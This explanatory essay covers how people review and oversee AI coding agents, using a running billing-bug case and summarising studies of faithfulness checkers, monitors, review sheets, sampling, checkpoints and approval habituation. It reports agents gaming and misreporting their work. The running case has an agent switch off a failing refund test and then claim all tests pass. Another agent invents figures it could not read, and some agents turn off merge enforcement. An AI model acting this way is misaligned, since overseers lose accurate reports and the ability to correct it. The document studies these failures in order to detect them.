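The same method works outside software. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. The models in that study are old by now, but the same check still applies. Each number in the spreadsheet is in effect a claim about a bill, so a reviewer can search the record for output that the agent could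 have taken it from, and in this case the record would have contained none.

### Letting a program do the checking

Checking every claim in a hundred reports by hand is impractical, so Yang and colleagues built a program called FaithDetector. It gives a language model, GPT-6 Astra, the report and the trajectory up to that point. The model picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record and labels it faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. It uses the four categories of unfaithful claim as a guide to what to look for. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

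They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports they had annotated. Precision is the share of a checker's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.

| | Precision, unfaithful claims | Recall, unfaithful claims | Precision, faithful claims | Recall, faithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 96.67% | 97.76% |
| Simple question | 78.75% | 59.71% | 90.20% | 95.83% |

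FaithDetector's headline score is a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple question. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low, and macro-F1 averages it over the two kinds of claim. The F1 for unfaithful claims alone is 88.91%, which is more relevant to a reviewer. The percentages imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed roughly 63 of them and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones.

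These are good results, but the test was easier than the job Ines's company has in mind. It left out claims whose truth the annotators could not determine from the record, and such claims will be common in daily use. The same researchers developed the detector and wrote the annotations, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors. Some false alarms came from excessive strictness. For example, FaithDetector rejected a claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent never confirmed it, although the installer normally creates that file.

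Another attempt at automatic checking went much worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge whether actions in the log supported a claim, and then compared 99 of its verdicts with a human coder's. The model found support for 67% of the claims and the coder for 36%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.185, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 99 claims were harder than average, because simple matching rules had already dealt with the easy ones, and the model was weaker than the one in FaithDetector. It isn't clear how much each of these contributed to the worse result.

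A company that wants an automatic checker should therefore try it on its own reports first, and could mark a few dozen claims by hand to see whether the checker is too strict or too lenient. Excess strictness would waste some of Ines's time, but a lenient checker would approve false reports.

A more modest use of software is to find the evidence and let a person judge it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that maps a session so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to the actions, files and checks behind it. Fixed rules extract the records, but an agent decides which records support which claim, so the links are interpretations. The researchers demonstrate the tool on worked examples but have not measured whether it helps reviewers catch more problems. Estes and colleagues propose something simpler, a short summary in which every item cites and quotes a step in the trajectory.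 A program confirms that the step exists and contains the quoted text, and the reviewer decides whether the text proves the point.

### False reports and intent to deceive

None of these counts shows that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues defined an overclaim so that nobody has to guess at intent, and a report can be false for several reasons other than deception.

An agent's report may describe its plan instead of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions in each report with the agent's stated plan and with the log. When agents followed their plans, the reports matched the log. The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan (rank correlation 0.55). If Ines's agent had planned to repair the function, add a test and pass all the tests, its report would be a fair description of that plan.

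Delegation may also explain a false report, because an agent that passes on a subagent's claim of a complete search may have no evidence that the claim is false. Training that rewards the appearance of success could also produce false reports, even if the agent has no plan to mislead.

The trials with the planted files come closer to showing that agents knowingly concealed a risk, because the agents had often mentioned it earlier in the same run. But an agent may have left the risk out of a short summary because it was unrelated to the assigned task. Better evidence of intent would be reasoning in which an agent considers what to hide, or an experiment in which agents report more accurately when they expect someone to check.

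Ines can decide about the pull request without settling whether the agent was careless or concealing something, since a contradicted claim is reason enough not to merge it yet. The answer matters more for what the company does afterwards. If the agent was careless, telling it to list every skipped test might solve the problem. If it was concealing something, it could give a false list, which is one more reason to get the list from the test program instead.

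## Presenting a run so that a reviewer can judge it

The agent's report is short but partly wrong, and the more reliable record of its 212 calls is too long for Ines to read. She needs something between the two, and its layout will affect what she notices.

Even an easy task can produce a log so long that hardly anyone would read it. Magentic-One is a system of five agents. One plans the work, and the others browse the web, handle files, write code and run it. When researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east, the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which Passi and Singh compare to the length of a research paper.

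The log comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), by Will Epperson and colleagues, which presents a tool for developers called AGDebugger. It shows the agents' messages, draws an overview of long conversations, and lets the developer go back to an earlier point and edit it. This suits someone who already suspects a fault and has time to hunt for it, but Ines doesn't suspect one. Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that a display should highlight the cues that let a person recognise a failure while they can still act on it, though choosing those cues is difficult.

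### What a reviewer needs to know

Estes and colleagues started with seven kinds of information that reviewers ask for, which Pascarella and colleagues had found in 900 review discussions between people. They added four that become pressing when an agent wrote the code. They then judged how well a trajectory provides each kind, and proposed rules a program could use to extract the relevant evidence.

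| What the reviewer needs to know | What the program would extract | Does the trajectory answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Would another solution be better? | Edits the agent dropped, and the checks that followed | Partly |
| How does the change work? | The agent's stated reasoning before each edit it kept | Partly |
| Why did the agent make it? | The same reasoning | Partly |
| How does it fit the surrounding code? | Files the agent read but did not change, and search results it never opened | Partly |
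| Is the change necessary? | Whether a failure appeared before the first edit | Partly |
| Should it be several changes? | Edits grouped by the goal they served | Partly |
| Does it need specialised expertise? | Nothing | Not at all |
| What evidence shows that it works? | Checks after the last edit, who wrote them, their outcome, and whether the agent altered one between runs | Partly |
| What else does it affect, and is it complete? | Searches for other uses of the edited code, and requirements the agent never acted on | Partly |
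| Does the description match the code? | Claims in the final message, compared with recorded events | Partly |
| Which agent, model and prompt produced it? | The run's metadata | Directly |

A "direct" answer means only that the information is in the record. "Partly" means the record contains signs a reviewer has to interpret. For instance, when a test passes, the reviewer still has to judge whether it exercised the change. Ines's company would have to keep its own list of people with specialised expertise, including the colleague who knows the billing code.

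Several of the rules would work well on the overnight run. The rule about altered checks would flag call 185, where the agent switched off the refund test. The rule about necessity would show that the agent read tickets and code before its first edit at call 34 but never reproduced the double charge.

The pricing decision is harder. The program would quote the agent's reason for choosing the new plan, which was an old comment in the code, and label it as the agent's explanation. But it would do the same for every edit the agent kept, and none of its rules would single this one out as the decision that affects what customers pay.

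Estes and colleagues want the result to be small enough to read beside the diff, so it leaves out anything the diff already shows, such as the list of changed files. It must also leave out passwords and other content that should not appear in a pull request.

No one has tested whether such summaries help people. The ratings in the table are the researchers' own judgments, which they illustrate with one real pull request. They plan to give reviewers the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted evidence, and to count how often each group approves an incorrect change. This is the right measure because a summary could make reviewers faster and happier without reducing the number of mistakes they approve.

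### How people have done with other displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 participants each on Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. In the first study, participants found the display long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. When the agent was ordering a pizza and side dishes for one participant, the log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed it, though the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

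In the second study, participants judged the answers from finished runs using three experimental summaries. They found the most errors with a summary built around the task's specification and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was "reasonable", and displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. Ines could easily make the same mistake with a timeline, because it would show her agent reading the tickets, trying a repair, finding that it broke something, trying another and running the tests, which is roughly what a good developer would do.

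The researchers then built an interface that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations). Accuracy hardly improved (0.18), and when participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a risk to consider when designing a tidy summary.

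Two other experiments suggest why showing the process may not be enough. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat log with a view of the agent's workflow. On one task, two of six participants found the error with the workflow view, and nobody found it with the chat log. On another, the agent had mistaken a fictional place in a CV for a European one, and the workflow view helped little because the mistake was in the content, not the order of the steps.

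In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. When they missed a silent defect, they were often still highly confident. They either ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, or saw evidence of it and misread it. Ines could make either mistake with the skipped refund test, by rerunning only the other tests or by assuming the skipped one was out of date. A display should therefore suggest a specific check as well as show the evidence.

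### What AI reviewers gain from a trajectory

The results are better when the reviewer is an AI agent. Luo and colleagues had three coding agents each complete 113 programming tasks, producing 339 implementations with trajectories. To establish what a good reviewer should find, they had a language model compare each implementation with a reference solution the agents hadn't seen. The model wrote 882 comments on problems in the agents' code.

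The researchers checked this procedure by trying a version of it on 100 pull requests written by people, using the code that was finally merged as the reference. The model's comments covered about 81% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. This is decent support for the comments, though a reference solution is only one valid design, so some differences from it may not be faults.

Two review tools, both running GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed the code with different amounts of help from the trajectory. Recall is the share of reference comments the tools found, averaged over the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. The costs and times are ranges of the medians across those combinations.

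| What the reviewer had besides the code base | Recall | Cost per review | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.03% | $0.36–0.56 | 1.9–2.4 |
| Diff and full trajectory | 25.87% | – | – |
| Diff and messages only | 29.03% | $0.45–0.60 | 1.9–2.9 |
| Diff and signals the reviewer selected from the trajectory | 27.83% | $0.60–0.91 | 2.2–3.4 |
| Diff first, then the trajectory to challenge the first assessment | 27.08% | $0.71–1.06 | 2.6–4.1 |
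| Diff and evidence-linked map | 30.35% | $1.13–2.06 | 3.2–7.1 |

The full trajectory helped least. Reviewers called up only about 10% of its text, and their recall fell slightly for code written by GPT-5.6 Sol. So a complete log can be unreadable in practice for software too.

An agent makes the evidence-linked map by reading the trajectory before the code and writing a list of questions. Each question links an event in the run to a place in the code, a case that might go wrong and a check that would settle the question. The reviewer then works through the questions, running at most ten focused checks. There is also a separate pass over the code to find anything the map missed.

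One example is a task involving FastAPI, a Python library for building web services. The agent had to add an option that could be on, off or unset, and an unset option was supposed to follow the setting around it. During the run, a test of which setting takes precedence failed. The agent repaired the code, and 11 tests passed. The map cited this episode and included the question of whether the repair also worked when one group of settings sat inside another. The reviewer tested such a case and found that the code had turned "unset" into "off". The abandoned first repair is a similar lead for Ines.

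Messages alone did nearly as well, although they are only the agent's claims. Even a wrong claim can be a useful lead, as the false message about hooks in cattrs was. When the researchers repeated one of the six combinations three times, messages and the map tied at 36.71%. Messages alone take fewer resources and may be just as good for routine changes.

Some of the improvement probably came from knowing what the user asked for, which must help a reviewer notice what is missing. Every version of the trajectory included the user's request or passed on its requirements, whereas reviewers with only the diff did not get the request. Luo and colleagues point out that almost all of the map's questions cite events beyond the request, but this does not show which information raised recall. Ines wrote the request herself, so she would gain less from seeing it again.

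The researchers did not measure precision, so we don't know what share of the reviewers' comments were wrong. Their figures add up to 1,945 comments with the diff alone and 1,994 with the map, which is too small a difference to explain the improvement. The map helped most with 51 reference comments that explained why an implementation had failed its task, where recall rose from 22.90% to 40.40%. That is the most encouraging result in the study, but the sample is small.

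The map also does not replace the diff. Of the 428 matches reviewers made with the diff alone, they missed 140 when they had the map. Some of these misses are due to chance, since two reviews under identical conditions would also differ. Even the best method missed about 70% of the reference comments, so a company could use such a review to find possible problems to investigate, but not to approve a change for merging.

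All of these reviewers were AI agents, so the percentages can't be used to predict what Ines would catch. The format might still suit her, because the typical map had eight questions, which she could read in a few minutes.

### Grouping evidence by behaviour

A list of questions is useful only if it includes the important ones. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied monitors, which here are language models that look through an agent's work and pick out decisions for the user to verify. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, rearranges the material before the monitor reads it. For a trajectory, it has four steps:

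1. Cut the trajectory into pieces of evidence. A tool call and its result form one piece, and each paragraph the agent wrote is another. Every piece keeps an identifier and its position in the run.
2. Group the pieces into behaviours. A behaviour combines what the user demanded, what the agent did about it and what the agent reported.
3. Group the behaviours by task, and link tasks when one follows another or refers back to it.
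4. Present the tasks to the monitor, with the latest marked as current and the others as history.

All four steps follow fixed rules and use no language model. The method is similar for a code base, except that a behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result, and the links join pieces of code that call one another or pass data.

On the overnight run, this would group the sentence "all tests pass" with the call that switched off the refund test, which is the comparison Ines needs. But she made only one request, so nearly all 212 calls might end up under the same task. Grouping would probably help more in a long conversation with many requests.

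Sun and colleagues tested eight models on three sets of 100 examples. For SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a task document and asked the monitor to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentioned. SilentSwap contains five changes per code base that contradict the document but pass all existing tests. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

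The table gives one score from each test, averaged over the eight models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test | What the score measures | Original material | Behaviour graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Missing requirements identified, with a penalty for wrong findings | 0.348 | 0.404 |
| SilentSwap | How precisely the monitor located the changed code | 0.405 | 0.558 |
| FeedbackTrace | Share of cases in which it cited at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.505 | 0.564 |

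The gain is largest for locating changed code. It is small on FeedbackTrace, the only one of the three that uses trajectories. With the method, GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse on two of the three FeedbackTrace scores, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse on two of the three SpecGAP scores.

Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three models and found that the monitor had usually been shown the evidence but misjudged it. Such misjudgments accounted for roughly 70% to 80% of the failures on the two tests that use code, and for every failure on FeedbackTrace. A better layout can put the disabled test next to the claim about tests, but the monitor still has to recognise that they conflict. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had much the same trouble.

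False alarms matter too, because a person has to deal with each one. For each test, the researchers gave three of the monitors 50 examples with a decision worth raising and 50 without. The graph reduced false alarms in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was GPT-5.6 Luna on SilentSwap, where they rose from 52% to 58%. On FeedbackTrace with the graph, Luna raised an alarm in 94% of the cases that deserved one and 84% of those that did not, so an alarm told a reviewer little about whether the case deserved attention. GLM-5.3 had a false alarm rate of 16% but caught only 54% of the real cases.

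The researchers also built the graph into a review procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, Codex without the procedure reported that a check of a connection to an outside service had passed. With the procedure, it found that the check had reused a stored response and never contacted the service, and told the user. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the procedure and in none without it. But the researchers ran each version only once, and the procedure also included checklists and prompts to stop and review, so a checklist without the graph might have done as well.

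### Checking the method at a glance

Passi and Singh describe an agent that reached an acceptable number by the wrong method. The agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. Ryo, the lead researcher, called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

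Anyone who checked only the output would have passed this analysis, but the same method could give a badly wrong answer on another group of flies. The team found the problem by reviewing how the agent had reached its result. A short summary could also have exposed it to anyone in the laboratory if it had included the line "Flies used in the average: 1".

Ryo had a quicker check for another task. An agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of a video. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, he can tell without reading any of the agent's code that something has already gone wrong with the data.

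A reviewer can't tell from the plot if every label is off by one frame. Python numbers the frames of a video from zero, and MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without correcting for this, each label describes the wrong moment, but the lines still alternate and the plot looks plausible.

Ryo's check works because he knows how flies walk. Ines knows that each customer should pay once for each day, which is just as simple. A small chart of last month's plan changes could show how many customers the old code and the new code each charge once or twice for the day of the switch, and she could read it in seconds. The chart would miss some errors too, because it wouldn't show whether a customer was charged for the right plan.

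### A window in the door

*Social Translucence* (Erickson and Kellogg, 2000) examines what helps people deal smoothly with each other face to face, and how computer systems could offer the same help. One of its examples is a door that might hit someone on the other side. A window in the door works better than a sign with a request to open it slowly, because people can see who is there.

They name three properties of what they call socially translucent systems. With the window, *visibility* means that the person opening the door can see someone behind it. *Awareness* means that the person opens the door carefully because they have seen someone there. *Accountability* arises because both people can see each other, so anyone who pushes the door anyway knows that the other person saw them.

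If every pull request has a note above it that reads "review carefully", Ines will soon stop noticing the note. An entry beside the green tick that reads "refund test switched off" is more useful because it shows her a specific problem she might run into.

Accountability is harder to transfer to agents. Erickson and Kellogg were designing for groups of people, who care what others think of them, and there is no good reason to expect the same of an agent. But a display can create some accountability among people. If it shows Ines's colleagues which items she checked before merging, she is less likely to merge the change without looking at the refund test. This is an inference from a design idea about people, and it would need testing like the rest.

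### A review sheet for the overnight run

The sheet below applies these findings to Ines's case. It starts with questions about the result and leaves out the timeline, because people found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of the process. Each row cites the calls behind it and ends with a specific check, since people who choose their own checks often run generic ones. The sheet has no overall score because a score could make Ines more confident without making her more accurate.

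Software could fill in most of the facts from the record, and the company would supply the usual check for each kind of entry. The pricing row is the least dependable, as it was in the full record, and here a person or a monitor also has to recognise that the choice matters. The company could test the sheet against the diff alone, as Estes and colleagues propose.

**Review sheet: double charge on the day of a plan switch**

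**Request:** Find out why customers who switch plans mid-month pay twice for the day of the switch, and fix it.

**Run:** Requested by Ines at 18:30; pull request opened at 02:20; 212 calls; one subagent. Model, instructions and permissions: see the full record.

**Agent's report:** Four claims, of which the record supports two, contradicts one and does not settle one.

| Question | What the record shows | Calls | Check before merging |
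|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the tests pass? | **No.** 318 passed. The refund test failed three times, and then the agent switched it off. | 160–186 | Ines reads the test's output and finds out whether the test or the repair is wrong. |
| Which plan pays for the day of the switch? | The agent chose the new plan. Reason, in its own account: an old comment in the code. | 31, 34 | The finance department confirms or changes the choice. |
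| Do customers now pay once? | The agent's own new test passed. No recorded run reproduced the double charge on the old code. | 186 | Ines runs last month's plan changes through both versions and counts the charges. |
| Did the agent find every affected place? | It corrected two. The subagent searched for only one function name. | 121–139 | A colleague who knows the billing code searches again. |
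| Do yearly invoices still work? | The first repair broke four tests. They passed after the second. | 97–104, 186 | Ines runs a batch of yearly invoices. |
| Did anything change outside the files? | The agent restarted the test database. Effect on other users: **not checked.** | 90 | Ines tells whoever runs the test machines. |

**Decision:** merge / return to the agent / hold

**Decided by, and rows checked:** ____________________

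## Spreading review over many runs

The review sheet lists six checks, and doing them properly might take Ines or a colleague an hour per run. Suppose the company's agents finish 200 runs a week. Spending an hour on each would keep five people busy full time, so most runs will get less than that and many will get no review at all. The company has to decide which runs to review and how much time to give each.

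### How much agent work people review

Estes and colleagues write that most pull requests from agents receive no review, and that about 80% of those that "non-owners" write with AI merge without explicit review. Both claims come from studies of AIDev, a public collection of GitHub pull requests that agents wrote or helped to write.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and 22.7% were reviewed only by other agents. People took a recorded part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

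The figure is probably low more because of the projects than because of the agents. In projects where the researchers could also look at people's pull requests, 71.1% of agent pull requests had a review, compared with 65.5% of people's, and a person took part in the review about equally often (30.1% and 30.8%). The researchers' counts imply that about 74% of agent pull requests in the remaining projects had no review. The figures also include pull requests that nobody merged, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

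The second claim comes from *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026), which added 174,567 pull requests made by people in the same projects and periods. A non-owner is someone who had no surviving lines in the project's code just before the project's first pull request written with AI. The study's summary gives the 80% figure for non-owners, but the detailed counts show 79.0% for everyone who worked with an agent and 86.8% for non-owners.

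| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| An agent, from its own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |
| A person working with an agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
| Non-owners within that group | 13,618 | 86.8% |
| A person without an agent | 140,042 | 19.8% |

The counting rule probably explains part of the large gap between 1.7% and 79.0%. Gao and colleagues ignored feedback from whoever opened the pull request. If an agent opens one from its own account, a comment from the developer who assigned the task counts as another person's feedback. If the agent uses the developer's account, the same comment doesn't count, so Ines could spend all morning reviewing the overnight run and it would still appear in the 79.0%.

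Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In their data, independent review of agents' work is more or less common than review of people's work, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. In the projects they followed over time, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026, so the older figures may overstate how much agent work now goes unreviewed.

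Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no sign that a reviewer had changed the work, through feedback or by editing the code, in 288 of 364 merged agent pull requests (79.1%). In the projects that *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares, 89% of agent pull requests got a review or comment from another account. Maintainers there were stricter with agents than with people. They merged 12% of the agent pull requests that no third party had approved, compared with 61% of the human ones.

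A recorded approval may not mean that a person looked at the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied the records of his own startup and found that for 71 of 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. A company that wants to know its own review rate should first decide whether a look from the person who set the task is enough, then count from its own records.

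### What random sampling can find

The simplest way to spread review is to pick runs at random. Suppose a share *p* of runs is faulty and a reviewer recognises every faulty run. The chance that *k* random reviews find at least one fault is then:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If reviewers recognise only some of the faulty runs they read, *p* must be multiplied by the share they recognise. The table shows how many reviews give a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

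| Share of runs that are faulty | Reviewers catch every fault | Reviewers catch a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 59 |
| 10% | 29 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,982 |

A quarter is a fairly realistic assumption, because the AI reviewers in Luo and colleagues' study found 23% of the reference comments when they had only the diff.

The formula treats the reviewed runs as a small part of a very large number of runs. For a single week, the company can calculate the exact chance of finding a fault. If two of the 200 runs are faulty and reviewers never miss a fault, they have to read 155 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they catch a quarter of faults, reading all 200 gives them only a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²).

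Random review is still worth doing because it is the only method here that estimates how often runs go wrong in general, including in ways nobody thought to look for. It works well for common faults but gives weak reassurance about uncommon ones. If perfect reviewers find no faults in 20 randomly chosen runs, the fault rate could still be up to about 14%.

The company needs rules that look directly for rare, serious faults. Suppose an agent switches off a refund test in one run out of 200. Twenty random reviews a week would include such a run about one week in ten. A program that searches every record for switched-off tests would flag every such run, provided the record captures the change. Agents also tend to repeat themselves, so once a reviewer finds one bad run, the company should search all the stored runs for the same fault.

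### Choosing runs by risk

Four questions cover most of what such rules can look for.

| Question | What it would flag in the overnight run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company undo the effects? | Charges to customers, once the new code is in use | Reversible mistakes that nobody notices in time to reverse |
| How far do the effects reach? | Code that bills everyone who switches plans | Serious harm to one customer, and small errors spread over many runs |
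| Is anything about the run new? | The agent's first change to billing, if it was the first | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
| Does the record contain a warning sign? | The skipped refund test, the abandoned repair and the subagent's narrow search | Anything the record leaves out |

These are judgments, and nobody seems to have measured how many faults each question finds. All of them are easy to apply badly. The question about undoing should cover what happens after the merge, because a developer can reverse the edit to the billing code in seconds, but the company can't so easily take back a month of wrong invoices. The number of changed lines can understate a change's reach, as with the pricing decision, which was a single comparison sign. It is better to list the parts of the code that affect money, access or personal data, and to flag any change to them.

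Whether a run counts as new depends on what the company compares. A new version of the model makes every run new in one respect, even if the tasks are routine, and flagging all 200 runs wouldn't help. It would be sensible to review a larger random sample of runs for a week or two instead.

Warning signs also become less useful if people have a reason to avoid triggering them. If a flagged run takes two days longer to merge, developers will gradually settle on instructions that produce unflagged runs, and some of those instructions will hide faults instead of preventing them. Random reviews of unflagged runs are the main protection against this.

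Any one serious answer should be enough to get a run reviewed, so the company should not average the answers into one risk score. A run that sends money to the wrong account can be small, familiar and free of warning signs, and in an average those three reassuring answers would offset the serious one.

### Where checkpoints belong

If an agent sends a refund at midnight, a reviewer who selects runs the next morning is too late to stop it. A checkpoint should therefore come just before any action that affects something outside the agent's workspace or can't be undone.

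Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working version of this. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse them later. A separate model checks most other actions, such as commands and requests to outside services, and can block them before they take effect. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

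Under these rules, the separate model would have considered the overnight run's database restart, because it was a command, but the edit that switched off the refund test would have gone through without review as an ordinary change to a project file. Ines's company would need its own rule for edits to tests, plus a checkpoint at the merge, where an ordinary file edit starts to affect customers.

A checkpoint also has to work at eleven at night, when Ines is away. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the run stops and a person has to step in. If no one is there, the process ends. That may waste some computing time, but Ines can restart the task in the morning.

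Some review steps cannot stop the action under review. Suppose an agent announces a refund, waits ten minutes for objections and then sends the money. If the reviewer rejects the refund in the eleventh minute, the customer will already have the money. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action stays possible, from an effective gate, which ties the decision to whatever carries out the action. In this example, the payment system should not send the money until the reviewer approves the refund, however long that takes.

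An agent can also add another edit after a reviewer approves its change, so that the company merges a version the reviewer never saw. Manji proposes a check that covers both cases. Before the merge, another account must have approved the exact final version, and the required tests must have started and finished successfully on that version.

When he applied this test to 332 recent merges, 24 failed it. In some cases, the approval arrived or the tests started only after the merge. The causes included agents that turned enforcement off for individual merges, and a script that recorded failed tests as passes. Some of the 24 were merges into working branches that the startup had deliberately left outside its controls. Every merge into the main code after 3 October passed. These records come from one company, but others can easily repeat the check. They could also submit a harmless change that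 ought to be rejected and see whether an agent can merge it.

### Approving by habit

If checkpoints require a person's permission very often, the person will stop reading the requests. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because people do it unreliably, then ask people to watch the automatic system for rare failures. When very little happens on a display, even a motivated person can't keep paying attention to it for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over.

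Permission requests from agents are a similar kind of display, since nearly all of them are harmless. Users approve 93% of requests according to Anthropic's description of how the automatic check works, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything. How people respond to the few requests they should refuse is what matters.

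Anthropic had an outside firm test this with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

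The comparison supports a product Anthropic was promoting. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so people may be more careful at work. The automatic check may do worse on less obvious dangers. In earlier tests on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic does not consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. But the fall from 17% to 5% is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument, and it is a good reason to ask people for permission rarely.

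People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Even so, if the agent had shown Ines a plan before she went home, and it had included the choice of who pays for the day of the switch, she would have had a decent chance of noticing that choice.

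Users can approve fewer actions and still oversee an agent closely. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, according to the text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. This requires someone to be watching, so it doesn't work for unattended overnight runs.

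Habit may also affect how people review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

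Yu and colleagues think declining scrutiny is the best explanation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving. If it was, reviewers were right to approve more of it. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of declining scrutiny because reviewers usually have less to write about changes they approve. These results are compatible with the trend Agarwal and colleagues found, because more agent pull requests could be getting a human review while the people who review many of them become easier to satisfy.

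### Agents as reviewers

Agents don't get tired after 50 requests, so the obvious way to cover 200 runs is to have agents review them all. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the results, covers 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects and groups the projects by how they had adopted AI reviewers. After agents joined, review time per thousand changed lines fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days in projects that had adopted AI gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 days in those that had moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier, simpler AI reviewers.

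Review quality did not improve. The researchers measured it through "review smells", habits associated with poor review, such as very large changes or missing context. Once AI reviewers were in use, between 69% and 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people had at least one smell, compared with roughly 73% to 94% of those reviewed wholly or partly by AI. Most of the difference came from a single smell, in which the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that uses one AI reviewer for everything will have that smell almost by definition. The study therefore provides little evidence that AI reviewers let more faults through, but it doesn't show that they catch more either.

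Some of the speed seems to come from brief human review. In many of the faster reviews, an agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change. That review adds very little protection if the agent's summary is wrong.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), the same team studied 278,790 review conversations about specific pieces of code. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. These rates don't measure accuracy, because developers can ignore good advice, but a company should expect its staff to spend time on many suggestions they won't use. Over 95% of agents' comments were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked what a change was for and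 shared what they knew about the project, which is how someone might have found out about the pricing decision.

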